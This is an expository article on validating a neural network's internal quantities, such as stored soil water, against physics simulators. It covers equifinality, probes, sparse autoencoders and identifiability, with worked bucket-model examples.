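# Checking a Model's Internal Quantities Against a Physics Simulator

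## What is being checked, and why accurate outputs do not settle it

A trained machine-learning model computes many values between its input and its output, called *internal quantities*. Researchers often give some of them a physical meaning, such as the water stored in a soil, the force where two objects touch, or the temperature inside a wall, and use that meaning to explain the output. Such an explanation is hard to check because in most cases nobody has measured the physical quantity. One way to check it is to compare the model's value with the *reference value*, which is the value a physics simulator gives for the same quantity. A physics simulator is a program that computes the behaviour of the same system from written-out equations.

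### A river and a bucket

A neural network that predicts a river's daily flow from rain and temperature might contain an internal signal that rises in wet weeks and falls in dry ones. The signal may track the water stored in the soil of the catchment (the land that drains to the river), which is the obvious interpretation. It may also be a running total of recent rain, or a sort of season counter, that happens to move as soil water does.

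The matching simulator can be very small. Treat the whole catchment as a single bucket with a hole in it:

S(t+1) = S(t) + P(t) − kS(t)

Here S(t) is the water in the bucket at the start of day t, in millimetres (the depth it would have if spread evenly over the catchment), and P(t) is the rain that falls on day t, in the same units. The fraction of the bucket's water that drains in one day is k, which is between 0 and 1, so kS(t) is the flow that reaches the river on day t. If the bucket holds 100 mm and k is 0.05, the river receives 5 mm that day, which is 500,000 cubic metres over a catchment of 100 square kilometres. This bucket doesn't include temperature. A fuller simulator would use it to model snow and evaporation, but neither is necessary for the argument.

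Hydrologists routinely use models of this family, usually with several buckets instead of one. *Effective catchment hydrologic representations are low-dimensional but interaction-dependent* (Wang, 2026) describes them as simplified accounts of how a catchment stores, transforms and releases rain. Wang also suggests a reason to expect something bucket-like inside a network. The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is often used to model river flow, carries a list of numbers from one day to the next and updates them as new weather arrives, much as the bucket does with S.

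A simulator is *white-box* when anyone can read its equations and every state in them. Given ten years of rain, the bucket produces a value of S for each day, which a researcher can compare with the network's signal for the same days. *Beware of complexity bias* (2026) describes hydrological models of this kind, unlike purely data-driven ones, as interpretable because their states and fluxes are physically meaningful. A white-box simulator is not necessarily accurate, however, and the bucket above is badly simplified even though it is completely open.

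### Three kinds of internal quantity

The claim "this number is the stored water" can apply to a network in three ways, and the work needed to compare the number with the simulator depends on the kind of quantity.

A *hidden state* is a number, or a pattern across many numbers, that the network learned to compute in training. Training doesn't specify what it should mean, and it has no label or units. To compare it with S, a researcher usually trains a probe, a small model that predicts S from the hidden state.

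A *learned parameter* is a coefficient that the training process sets in an equation. If a designer keeps the bucket and lets a network choose k for each catchment from its soil type and slope, the explanation is a statement about drainage, such as "this catchment releases a twentieth of its store per day". The natural reference is the k of a simulator for the same catchment.

The designer fixes the physical meaning of a *named variable* in advance by building an equation around it. If the model contains the water balance, with a slot for S in millimetres, a reader can compare the number in that slot directly with the simulator's value. Li, Qi and colleagues (2026) built a model of this sort, LandWM, in *Learning Land-Surface Hydrology World Model from Satellite Observations*. It has five water stores, including the water in the top five centimetres of soil, on a grid of nine-kilometre cells.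 Training can still fill a named slot with something other than the quantity the designer intended.

### Why nobody has the labels

A simulator is needed mainly because stored water is hard to measure. Flow is easier to measure, since a gauge at the catchment outlet records roughly the variable that the model predicts, though with larger errors when the water is very high or very low.

The hydrologist Keith Beven (2005), in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis*, pointed out that modelled and measured soil moisture are often different quantities with the same name. The model's value might be an average over a patch of ground several metres across and over a whole time step. A field measurement gives the water content of one small sample at one moment, or an electrical instrument's average over a few tens of centimetres. Radar between two boreholes covers several metres, which is closer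 to the model's scale, but converting the radar signal into an amount of water requires another model with its own parameters.

Satellites do not remove the difficulty, because they record microwave brightness or the strength of a reflected radio signal, as Li, Qi and colleagues note. Sensors in the ground sample only a tiny fraction of the land. No instrument measures k, so hydrologists estimate it by fitting the bucket model to the flow.

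Usually, a model is trained on an output that people can measure, but the explanation uses quantities that they can't.

### The same flow from the wrong store

A network that predicts the river's measured flow well for ten years may still have the stored water wrong.

Two buckets can produce the same flow while holding different amounts of water, so an accurate flow doesn't show that the store is accurate. On a given day, 100 mm of water with k = 0.05 produces a flow of 5 mm, and so does 50 mm with k = 0.10. The match can also last longer than a day. Under steady rain, a bucket fills until its store reaches S = P/k, and from then on the flow equals the rain whatever k is. With 5 mm of rain a day, both buckets keep producing 5 mm of flow for as long as the rain lasts, even though one holds twice as much water as the other.

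When the rain stops, the flows diverge. The table also includes a third bucket. It has the original k but holds 40 mm of water that never drains, so its flow is k(S − 40).

| Bucket | Store and flow on the last wet day | After 1 dry day | After 10 dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0.05 | 100 mm, 5.00 mm/day | 95 mm, 4.75 mm/day | 59.9 mm, 2.99 mm/day |
| k = 0.10 | 50 mm, 5.00 mm/day | 45 mm, 4.50 mm/day | 17.4 mm, 1.74 mm/day |
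| k = 0.05, 40 mm undrainable | 140 mm, 5.00 mm/day | 135 mm, 4.75 mm/day | 99.9 mm, 2.99 mm/day |

A flow record that includes dry spells therefore rules out the bucket with the doubled k, but it can never rule out the bucket with the undrainable water, because that bucket's flow matches the original's on every day under any rain. The bucket with the undrainable water also satisfies the water balance, and it is a realistic case, since real soils hold water that neither gravity nor plants remove.

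A neural network has even more freedom, because nothing obliges it to conserve water or to use one k in two places. It can carry a signal H that is always half of S. Half the rain goes in, a fraction k drains away each day as before, and the output step multiplies H by 2k. The predicted flow is then identical to the bucket's, in wet weather and dry, with half the water. (This one is at least easy to forgive: a change of units would repair it.)

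Hydrologists call this *equifinality*, meaning that different internal states or parameters give equally good outputs. Beven traces the word to the study of landforms, where similar hills and valleys can arise from different processes and histories. He brought it into environmental modelling in 1993. He argues that many acceptable representations usually fit the data because models have too many adjustable parts for the information in the measurements. Adding detail to a model without adding measurements makes the problem worse. He allows that a catchment's dominant response may be fairly unambiguous even when the models that reproduce it are not. The table is consistent with this, since the record determines how fast the river recedes but not how much water is in the ground.

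*A calibration framework for high-resolution hydrological models* (2020) describes the result as simulated flow that may be "right for the wrong reasons", and finds the problem most pronounced when there are many parameters and few kinds of observation. A network trained only on flow is close to the extreme case, with thousands of weights and one measured variable. The problem also occurs beyond textbook bucket models. In *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026), Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues trained versions of one water model that fit the observations about equally well but disagree widely about how much evaporation passes through plants.

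LandWM shows the gap between output and state more clearly, because Li, Qi and colleagues first tested it in a synthetic world where they knew the soil water exactly. They trained several versions to forecast satellite signals. In the full version, physical equations connect the named store to what the satellite would measure. In another, a neural network replaces those equations, and in a "black box" version a generic recurrent network also replaces the water balance. The forecasts hardly differed. Every version that received the rain and trained on multi-day forecasts had an error score between 3.82 and 4.16, where lower is better, against 6.44 for a version that received no rain. But over ten-day forecasts, the named store's correlation with the true soil water was 0.83 in the full version, 0.18 with the neural network in place of the satellite equations, and −0.10 in the black box.

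The same split appears in real measurements. The synthetic test likely favored the full version, because its satellite signals came from the same family of equations that the full version has built in. Against 28 soil sensors in the U.S. Southern Great Plains, the full model's store reached a median correlation of 0.82. The store in the version with neural satellite equations reached only 0.32, though that version forecast the satellite signals just as well. A probe trained on the sensor readings still found the soil water in the second model, with a correlation of 0.81, so the information was in the model but not in the store meant to represent it.

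Whether a wrong store matters depends on how the model is used. The model can still be adequate for forecasting tomorrow's flow in weather like that of the training years. If the store and k are wrong together, it is inadequate for predicting flow in a long drought, because after ten dry days the bucket with the doubled k gives little more than half the true flow. *Beware of complexity bias* cites a 2016 result in which around 40% of failures to extrapolate to unseen climates were due to a wrong choice of parameters during calibration. A farmer who asks how much water the soil holds needs the store itself, which may be impossible to determine from the flow record.

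Inaccurate output is evidence against a model's internal quantities. If the river in its output recedes too fast, something inside the model is wrong. Accurate output is much weaker evidence that those quantities are right, because many models with wrong internal quantities also produce it.

### Match, use and understanding

The question "Is this a good explanation?" combines several questions. Wetzel, Ha and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Machine Learning in Physics*, complain that "interpretable" and "explainable" have many different meanings, and they classify interpretations in five ways, one of which is whether they verify a concept the researcher already had in mind or discover a new one. Comparison with a simulator is verification, because the researcher has to propose a concept such as "stored water" before there is anything to compare. Such a comparison could still be testing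 any of three different things.

Does the quantity match the world? For example, if the network's signal converts to 100 mm of water, did the ground hold about 100 mm?

The signal might match the stored water perfectly and have no effect on the predicted flow, so whether the model uses the quantity is a separate question. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) split the network f into two stages, f₁ from the input to an internal state Z, and f₂ from Z to the output. The state Z contains a model of some feature of the world if a simple function g, applied to Z, returns that feature. For the river, g(Z) would have to equal the stored water. But Z may consist of two parts, Z₁ and Z₂, where g recovers the stored water from Z₁ and f₂ depends only on Z₂. They therefore add a separate condition for use, which is that some aspect of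 the output must follow from g(Z). They also don't infer an internal model from perfect accuracy. Their example is a program that always gives the correct next state of a tic-tac-toe board by reading it from a lookup table, though it would be odd to say that the program has a model of the game.

Whether a person understands a description of the model's internal state is a separate question from whether the description is correct. An engineer may find "the soil is nearly full" clear even when it is false, and learn nothing from a correct list of 256 hidden values.

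The three do not always coincide in practice. Suppose the flow prediction really does depend on a store that is 40 mm too high. Then "The network predicts a high flow because its store is high" describes the network correctly but is wrong about the catchment. Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) describe a related problem in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of 362 publications on how to evaluate explanations of AI models. When people grade explanations against human-annotated reasons, a truthful explanation of a model with implausible reasoning gets a low score. The review's framework separates *fidelity* (the explanation reflects the model's true reasoning) from *plausibility* (it fits what people expect), and the researchers stress that the two need not go together.

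Comparing a model's internal quantity with a simulator gives evidence about whether the quantity matches the world, as far as the simulator can be trusted. Testing whether the model uses the quantity requires an intervention, which means deliberately changing the internal state to see whether the output responds as it should under the laws of physics. Even a successful intervention usually settles only part of the question. A simulator can't test human understanding, which requires human subjects.

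### Two practices with similar names

The *white box model check* is one of the 41 groups of metrics in the review by Dembinsky and colleagues, who found it in 12 publications. It resembles the comparison described here, but uses a model whose reasoning is already known to test an explanation method. A researcher takes a transparent model, such as a linear regression, a decision tree or a small network with hand-set weights, and applies the method to it. The method typically scores how much each input contributed to the output. Because anyone can read the model's reasoning, the correct scores are known. The researcher measures the method's error against them, or counts how many of the influential inputs it found.

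The bucket would work well for testing an explanation method. Unrolling its equation gives the flow on day t as a weighted sum of past rain (plus a remnant of the initial store that fades with time), where rain that fell j days earlier has weight k(1 − k)^(j−1). With k = 0.05, yesterday's rain has weight 0.05 and the rain of ten days ago about 0.032. A method passes if it returns those weights. That result shows something about the method, on a model that nobody needed explained, but nothing about the stored water in the river network, where the trained model is tested against the bucket.

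The same review describes a closer parallel, the evaluation of explanations on synthetic datasets, whose makers know which features decide the answer. Evaluators compare an explanation with the reasoning they intended the model to learn. According to Dembinsky and colleagues, this comparison assumes that a model that predicts accurately also reasons as intended. The assumption fails under equifinality, and the review cites work in which two models with the same external behaviour had radically different inner workings.

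*Simulatability* is how accurately someone who receives an explanation can predict the model's outputs. The "simulator" is the person or language model making the predictions, not a physics simulator. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) distinguishes forward simulation, where the predictor sees an input and the explanation, from counterfactual simulation, where the predictor sees an explanation of one case and predicts the model's output on an altered input. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) uses counterfactual simulation in two phases, one without the explanation and one with it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), an automated agent replaces the human, and the score is the accuracy of an agent trained with explanations minus that of an agent trained without them.

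An explanation can do well on this measure and still be wrong about the world. Suppose one person is told that the store holds 100 mm of water and that a twentieth of it drains each day. Another is told that the store holds 140 mm, of which 40 mm never drains, and that a twentieth of the rest drains each day. Both will predict the flow equally well on any day and with any rainfall, including rainfall the experimenter has altered, but at most one has been told the right amount of water.

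The score also depends on the predictor. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers trained models to explain their own behaviour and used five language models as predictors. The trained models' explanations helped the weak predictors and hurt the strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims about what would change the answer, and those claims were often false.

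## Choosing the simulator and the quantity to compare

A researcher who wants to check how a neural network for river modeling represents stored water first has to decide how to use the simulator. It can generate both the training data and the reference values, or it can supply only the reference values for a network trained on real measurements. This choice determines whether the result is about a simulated world or a real catchment, and how accurate the reference can be.

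### An exact reference or real data

In a *simulated-data check*, the simulator generates all the model's training data and also records states that are left out of that data. For the river network, a researcher would run the bucket on ten years of rain, train the network on the rain and the resulting flow, and set S aside. The reference then has no error, because S is the exact amount of water stored in the simulation that produced the training data.

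The synthetic world in which Li and colleagues tested LandWM is an example. They ran three years of six-hourly weather on a 64-by-64 grid and added random noise to the satellite signals. They also removed all rain after a chosen moment and reran the world from the same state, which is impossible with a real landscape. This gave them the exact amount of soil water that the rain had caused.

A good score on this check shows that the model learned the quantity in the simulated world. Real catchments have cracks, ditches and forests that the bucket lacks, so a network trained on a real river may store something else. The check is also too easy if the simulator and the model share their equations. Li and colleagues therefore gave the synthetic soil two layers and used infiltration and drainage rules that differ from LandWM's, though they reused its satellite equations.

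In a *side-by-side check*, the model learns from real measurements, and the researcher runs a simulator for the same place and dates. The result concerns a real catchment, but the simulator's values are only estimates. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, had no measurements of snow or soil water for their two river basins, so they compared a network's memory cells with the states of an established hydrological simulator. They call this substitute "far from optimal". They trusted it only for trends, so they tested whether the cells rise and fall with the simulator's stores and did not compare the amounts. Either the model or the simulator may be wrong when they disagree, and they may share an error even when they agree.

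A *reanalysis* belongs with the side-by-side checks, although it is easy to mistake for a set of measurements. A weather centre makes one by rerunning a weather model over past decades and correcting it with observations. Hydrologists often take soil water from a land reanalysis called ERA5-Land. According to ECMWF, the European weather centre that produces it, ERA5-Land is a single run of a land-surface simulator without this correction, so observations affect it only through the weather that drives the run. Lees, Reece and colleagues (2022) used it as a reference in *Hydrological concept formation inside long short-term memory (LSTM) networks*. They listed as a drawback that its soil moisture is modelled, so they repeated the comparison with a satellite product.

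### What the simulator has to get right

Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, describe many simulators of complex systems as black boxes themselves. A researcher should therefore check that the simulator can output the state in question at every time step, with its units and definition.

The remaining tests use terms from engineering. In a 2012 report, a committee of the U.S. National Academies defines *verification* as determining how accurately a program solves its equations, and *validation* as determining how well the model represents the real world for its intended use.

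Verification has two parts. *Code verification* checks whether the program does what it was meant to do, usually by running cases with known answers. If 5 mm of rain falls every day on an empty bucket with k = 0.05, the store must reach 40.1 mm after ten days and then approach 100 mm. *Solution verification* estimates how much error the numerical method adds. Suppose water drains continuously, following dS/dt = P − kS, and the daily equation approximates this. With k = 0.05 and no rain, 100 mm shrinks to 60.7 mm in ten days, and the daily steps give 59.9 mm, which is close enough for most purposes. With k = 0.5, 100 mm shrinks to 36.8 mm after two dry days, but the daily steps give 25 mm. Hourly steps would reduce that error to less than half a millimetre.

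The committee wants the simulator's error estimated separately for each quantity, because a simulator can approximate one quantity very well and another poorly. When the check uses simulated data, the simulator's values are exact for the simulated world even if its code is faulty, so a network that matches them may have learned incorrect physics from a bug.

Validation matters most when the claim is about the real world. The National Academies' *Model Validation and Prediction*, a chapter of the same report, rejects the statement that a model is "validated" without further detail. The statement should specify which quantity was validated, how accurately and under what conditions. By this rule, matching daily flow at the gauge does not validate a simulator's soil water values.

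The distinction is important because equifinality affects simulators too. *Behind the scenes of streamflow model performance* (Bouaziz, Fenicia and colleagues, 2021) compared twelve simulators that eight research groups had fitted to the measured flow of the Ourthe, a river in the Belgian Ardennes. In later years all twelve reproduced the flow well, with a median Nash-Sutcliffe efficiency above 0.7 (1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the mean). But their internal quantities differed widely. The amount of water that the root zone can hold for plants ranged from 74 to 277 mm, and the typical yearly maximum of stored snow in a smaller catchment within the Ourthe's from 3 to 15 mm.

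Around September 2016, the root zone was about 1% full in one simulator and 24% full in another, compared with 55% in a satellite-based estimate. Both simulators still produced a flow close to the measured one. In the drier simulator, evaporation nearly stopped for days at a time, which Bouaziz and colleagues consider unlikely in a catchment that is about half forest. But they rejected none of the twelve simulators, because the satellite estimates are also uncertain.

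Choosing one of these twelve simulators as the reference for stored water largely determines the result. The compared quantity therefore needs independent evidence from soil sensors or satellites, or at least similar values from several simulators with different equations. Checking that the water balance closes is a quick additional test. One of the twelve simulated 707 mm of evaporation a year, while the median simulator gave 522 mm, although their river flows were similar. Its automatic calibration had skipped the step that makes the balance close.

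### Keeping the reference independent

Even a good reference can agree with the model for an uninteresting reason. If both receive the same rain, both will rise in wet weeks. The bucket gives an idea of how much agreement the rain alone can produce. Take two buckets that drain the fractions k₁ and k₂ per day, write a₁ = 1 − k₁ and a₂ = 1 − k₂, and let the rain vary randomly with no link between one day and the next. The correlation between the two stores is then

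r = √[(1 − a₁²)(1 − a₂²)] / (1 − a₁a₂)

For the two buckets compared earlier, with k₁ = 0.05 and k₂ = 0.10, r is 0.94 despite their very different stores. The seasons in real weather would usually raise r further. Bouaziz and colleagues saw the same effect when total storage varied over a range of 200 to 220 mm in most of their simulators, and they attributed this similarity partly to the identical weather data.

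Baselines can measure how much of the agreement comes from shared inputs, but a better design reduces that share by using cases where the inputs differ. Li and colleagues looked at storms that a rain gauge had recorded but the satellite rain estimate used by LandWM had missed. The model's soil water still moved towards the soil sensor's reading, because LandWM also receives satellite signals that depend on how wet the ground is. A running total of the satellite rain could not have produced this change. The same approach works with a simulator if the simulator receives the gauge rain, the model receives the satellite rain, and the two are compared on days when the rain inputs differ.

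The check is circular if the simulator's states were the network's inputs or training targets. For example, a network trained to reproduce ERA5-Land soil moisture will agree with ERA5-Land. Lees and colleagues avoided this because their network neither received nor predicted soil moisture or snow depth. They also argue that the reference is independent of the training data, since ERA5-Land uses no soil-moisture observations and the network learned from a separate, observational dataset. The two datasets are still not fully independent, because their weather records describe the same storms.

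Leaks can be less obvious. The satellite files for LandWM contain signal-quality ratios that, together with the viewing geometry, explain 96% of the variance in the reflected signal. Li and colleagues kept these ratios out of the component that predicts the signal. Otherwise, that component could have predicted the signal from itself. Including a soil-wetness index in a river network's inputs would spoil a check of stored water in a similar way.

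The flow record can be another source of shared error if researchers fitted the simulator and trained the network on data from the same gauge. A gauge records water level, which hydrologists convert to flow. Bouaziz and colleagues cite typical uncertainties of 12% for average flows and 34% for low ones. If the converted flow is too high every dry summer, the network and the simulator may both store too much water to supply it.

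### Which quantity to compare

The quantity should be one that the task requires. Kratzert and colleagues chose one basin where 56% of the precipitation falls as snow and another where none does. A network for the second basin doesn't need a snow store, so lacking one is not a fault. Likewise, a river-flow network doesn't need to represent the 40 mm of undrainable water in the earlier example.

A model's output may also lack the quantities needed for a direct comparison. *HydroTuring* (2026), a set of physics tests for hydrological models, includes results for a flood-forecasting LSTM that outputs only flow. Only 11 tests could produce a score, and another 24 required evaporation, storage or heat fluxes. To check those quantities in a model like this, the researcher needs access to its hidden states.

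The soil depth chosen for comparison can change which of a model's water stores appears to match. *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling* (2026) describes PECAN, a model trained only on river flow, with a fast-draining and a slow-draining store. In one version, the fast store correlated better with satellite-based moisture near the surface, and the slow store with moisture in the root zone. In another, both stores correlated better with moisture in the root zone. Comparing only surface moisture would not have shown this difference.

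Units need similar care. ERA5-Land gives soil moisture as a volume fraction, and its top layer is 7 cm thick. LandWM gives its surface store in millimetres, and the store covers 5 cm. A fraction of 0.30 is 21 mm of water in ERA5-Land's layer and 15 mm in LandWM's, so a comparison in millimetres would show a 6 mm error even when the moisture fractions are identical.

A mismatch in the time step can cause larger errors. When the LSTM in the *HydroTuring* trial received hourly records in place of daily records of the same weather, its runoff volume changed by 73.8% of the precipitation, because the network treated each hourly rate as a daily depth. ERA5-Land's hourly runoff values accumulate from midnight, so the noon value is the total for twelve hours. To get the runoff for a single hour, the researcher has to subtract the previous hour's value.

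Finally, the quantity must vary enough in the test data. If a soil stays nearly full during the test years, a constant will match it about as well as a real water store would. Snow in the Ardennes is also a poor choice, because the stores are so small that a few millimetres determine the result. In addition, Bouaziz and colleagues could use only 32% of the satellite observations of snow cover there.

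### What to hold out

Neither the network nor any probe should be trained on the test data. A probe trained on the reference values for the test days can memorise them even if the network was not trained on those days.

Holding out later years tests the quantity under new weather in a place the model was trained on. Kratzert and colleagues trained on the first 15 of about 33 years, selected the model on the next few, and kept roughly 13 years for the comparison with the simulator. The years should stay in blocks because consecutive days are so similar. With k = 0.05, 95% of today's stored water is still there tomorrow, so the training data would contain a near copy of any test day picked at random. Video frames have the same problem. *RigidBench* (2026) reports a search for the positions of simulated objects inside a video generator, in which the researchers split the data by whole videos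 so that frames from one clip could not appear in both the training and test sets.

Testing a probe on places left out of its fit shows whether the quantity keeps its meaning elsewhere. Lees and colleagues fitted a single probe to 669 British catchments, which prevents each catchment from having its own conversion. A researcher can go further by leaving whole catchments out of the fit. A new place may still be an easy test. When Bouaziz and colleagues applied parameters fitted to the Ourthe to the neighbouring Semois, all the simulators reproduced the wider swings in storage that satellites record there. But the Semois gets 37% more precipitation in winter, and because the parameters were unchanged, the weather was the main remaining explanation for the wider swings.

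Holding out physical parameter values tests whether the quantity still matches the simulator when the system itself changes. In an example from the National Academies, engineers have timed a bowling ball, a basketball and a baseball falling from heights of up to 60 m, and want to know how long a softball takes to fall 100 m. The softball's size and density are within the range of the tested balls, but its surface may differ, and the drop is higher than any tested. The committee says that it is an open question how much extra error to allow for this, and that when a problem has many parameters, almost any new case is an extrapolation in some respect. Naming the held-out parameter and its range is therefore more informative than saying that the model "generalises".

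A simulator makes such a hold-out easy to arrange. For the bucket, a researcher could leave out every catchment with k between 0.06 and 0.08, and then, as a harder test, every catchment with k above 0.10. The visible scene should not reveal the parameter. *OneWorld* (2026), a study of models that predict video, uses simulated runs that begin with the same picture under different physical settings, so that only the later motion can distinguish them. A researcher can also hold out a range of times instead of parameter values. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) studies networks trained to satisfy differential equations, and tests whether the links between internal layers and quantities such as mass or damping persist at times increasingly far beyond the training range.

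### From the claim to the design

The claim determines most of these choices, so it is best to write it down before running anything.

| Claim | Arrangement | Hold-out | Minimum evidence about the simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the simulated world, the network computes the stored water | Simulated data | Whole runs with new rain | The code passes cases with known answers, and the numerical error in the store is small |
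| It still does so when the soil drains differently | Simulated data | Values of k, first inside and then beyond the training range | The same, repeated at the held-out values of k |
| In this real catchment, the network's signal rises and falls with the stored water | Side by side | A block of later years | The above, plus a flow that matches the gauge and sensor or satellite support for the timing of the store |
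| It does so in catchments it has never seen | Side by side | Whole catchments, some with similar weather and different soils | The same support for timing in the held-out catchments |
| The ground here holds 100 mm | Side by side, with direct measurements where possible | Later years that include long dry spells | Evidence for the amount of water at the same depth, with an error range |
| The stored water will be right in a drought worse than any on record | Both | Simulated droughts beyond the training range, and the driest real years | Verification in the simulated droughts, and evidence for the amount of water in the driest real years |

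## Matching internal states to the simulator's variables

The bucket model represents stored water with one labelled variable, S. An LSTM trained on the same river may have 256 unlabelled hidden values, and perhaps no single one corresponds to S.

A network may represent the stored water, S, in a single unit, perhaps inverted or on another scale. It may also spread S across many units or encode it as the difference between two. The water in the bucket equals its initial contents plus all the rain that has fallen so far, minus all the flow that has left. A network could keep total rain and total flow in separate units. Both totals would climb year after year and neither would resemble S, but their difference plus the initial contents would equal S exactly.

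A researcher needs a rule for turning the network's numbers into a value to compare with the simulator's. With a more flexible rule, the researcher can find quantities in more forms, but a good score is also easier to get.

### Named variables and single units

A named variable can be compared directly with the simulator's value in the same units, without a search. A match in both timing and amount is good evidence that the variable holds the quantity it is named for, because nothing in the comparison was fitted to the simulator. Part of the match can still come from the rain that drives both. A poor match shows only that this variable does not hold the quantity. The quantity may be elsewhere in the model, as it was in the version of LandWM with neural satellite equations.

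For a hidden state, the most restrictive method is to correlate every unit with S and keep the one with the strongest correlation. Li and colleagues cite a well-known success from outside physics in their discussion of world models. A network trained to predict the next character of Amazon reviews had one neuron that was a state-of-the-art predictor of whether the reviewer was pleased. If a single unit tracks the simulator's soil water in held-out years, the network has a compact signal for soil water or for something correlated with it.

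The second possibility is hard to exclude. In the bucket, flow is kS, so within one catchment the store and the flow are perfectly correlated, and a unit that matches one also matches the other. In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) give the example of a circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Two physical laws link them, so only two can vary freely. For the river, testing the unit across catchments with different k would help, because a unit that represents flow can't keep the same relation to S in all of them.

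Searching many units also raises the best score by chance. Joshi and colleagues show that the highest correlation among m units of pure noise is roughly √(2 ln m / n) for n independent samples, which is about 0.33 for 256 units and 100 samples. A low score isn't conclusive either, because a single-unit search would miss the two running totals completely.

### Linear and non-linear probes

A linear probe uses all the units at once. If h₁(t) to hₘ(t) are the hidden values on day t, the probe predicts the store as

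Ŝ(t) = b + w₁h₁(t) + … + wₘhₘ(t)

and training chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σₜ (S(t) − Ŝ(t))² + penalty

The network's own weights stay frozen, unlike in fine-tuning, and a penalty discourages the probe from using large weights to fit noise in the data. Ridge regression uses the penalty λ Σ wⱼ², where wⱼ is the probe's weight on unit j and λ sets the penalty's strength. It shrinks all the weights and spreads them across units that carry nearly the same signal. The elastic net uses λ[α Σ |wⱼ| + ½(1 − α) Σ wⱼ²], where α is between 0 and 1. Its absolute-value term sets many weights to exactly zero, so the probe relies on fewer units. When several units are near copies, the penalty largely determines which of them get weight, so the weights are a poor guide to which units carry the quantity.

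A high score shows that a weighted sum of the hidden values gives S. The probe can easily recover the difference between the running totals by using weights of 1 and −1. River-flow studies have moved from examining single cells to probing the whole state.

A probe may compute a simulator variable itself rather than find it in the network. The bucket's store S, like its flow, is a weighted sum of past rain. Suppose a network only keeps the last 100 days of rain in 100 separate units. Older rain makes up less than 1% of the average store, so a linear probe on those units would reproduce S almost perfectly even though the network never computed it.

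Li and colleagues call an internal model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the input gives the same quantity. The plain bucket fails this condition because a linear function of the rain record already gives S. A simulator with snow, evaporation and a soil that overflows when full is a better reference, since its store is not a linear function of the weather.

A non-linear probe replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, usually with one or two hidden layers, and can recover quantities that no weighted sum can. In one of Joshi and colleagues' examples, two units a₁ and a₂ encode a voltage as √(a₁² + a₂²), and neither unit predicts it alone. A high score shows that the hidden state still contains the information in some form. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026), a study of models that predict the effects of actions, uses the score to measure what the whole representation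 retains, regardless of how its coordinates line up with the true ones.

Li and colleagues point out that if the probe is very complex, its success mostly shows that the input contained enough information and that the network merely preserved it. *Control tasks* help estimate how much of the score comes from the probe itself.

### Searching the features of a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder produces a list of candidate quantities without using the reference. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each hidden state as

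h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_M d_M

Each d is a direction in the space of hidden values, called a *feature*. There are usually many more features than units. The activations z vary with the input, and nearly all of them are zero for any one input. In the standard version, described in *Beyond Linear Superposition* (2026), training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the activations. Another version keeps only the K largest activations. The method assumes that a network fits more concepts than it has units by giving each concept its own direction. According to *Beyond Linear Superposition*, this assumption may not suit weather models, because sums of directions may capture the atmosphere's thresholds and saturation effects badly.

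The researcher then compares every feature's activation with the simulator's variable. A feature that matches is more convincing than a probe that matches in one respect, since nobody trained the feature to fit that variable. But comparing thousands of features makes it more likely that some will match by chance.

Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026), in *Sparse probes and murky physics*, ran such a search on Walrus, a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on nineteen physical scenarios. They used simulations of shear flow, where layers of fluid slide past each other, and took *enstrophy*, a measure of how strongly the fluid is swirling, as the reference. The best of 22,528 features had a rank correlation of 0.85 with enstrophy over time in one simulation. Shuffling the enstrophy values gave a significance threshold of 0.30, and about a tenth of the features, more than 2,000, exceeded it.

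In the maps, however, a feature's pattern could change completely from one time step to the next, and some features that formed clear patches in one simulation lost them in another with different physical settings. The 0.85 shows that the feature and the enstrophy share a trend over time, but it is weak evidence that Walrus has an enstrophy feature.

The features also depend on the autoencoder. In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts global weather in six-hour steps. GraphCast has 512 hidden values at each of 40,962 points on the globe, and their autoencoder represented each set of 512 using at most 32 of its 4,096 features. Their reference data were recorded cyclone positions and air pressure from the ERA5 reanalysis.

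One feature, number 613, was active in roughly the right places, with a median overlap with the cyclones of 0.512, where 1 is perfect. The next best feature had 0.203. When Liu and colleagues trained the autoencoder five times on the same layer with different random starts, the leading feature changed, and its overlap ranged from 0.345 to 0.512. GraphCast itself was the same each time, so the match between feature 613 and cyclones applies to only one decomposition of the model. The general arrangement recurred, with several features related to each attribute and a smaller group related to both position and pressure pattern.

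### What the data can determine

Some quantities have no unique place in a network, however good the search. Suppose the catchment has a western store A and an eastern store B, each with its own rain and the same k. The river's flow is k(A + B), so on a day when A is 60 mm, B is 40 mm and k is 0.05, the flow is 5 mm.

A network whose two units hold A and B predicts this correctly. If we rotate the pair by 45 degrees, the units hold (A + B)/√2 = 70.7 and (B − A)/√2 = −14.1. The flow is still 5 mm if the output step multiplies the first unit by √2k and ignores the second. Any other angle works, as long as the output weights rotate with the units. Even if the output step has to multiply the plain sum of the two units by k, the units could hold A + B/2 = 80 and B/2 = 20. The network could also carry only A + B and drop the difference.

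All these networks predict the same flow on every day, so the flow record determines A + B but not how the water divides. *Identifiability* concerns whether the data and the model's structure determine an internal quantity, and which changes to it they leave possible. Which comparison is fair depends on those changes.

| What may still differ | What the two units might hold | Comparison it allows |
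|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A and B in millimetres | Direct comparison of values |
| Order and scale | 3B and −A/2 | Correlation, one unit per store |
| Order, and a smooth reversible curve for each store | B³ and log A | Rank correlation, one unit per store |
| Linear mixing | A + B/2 and A/2 + B | Linear probe on both units |
| Any smooth reversible change of the whole set | A + B³ and B | Non-linear probe on both units |

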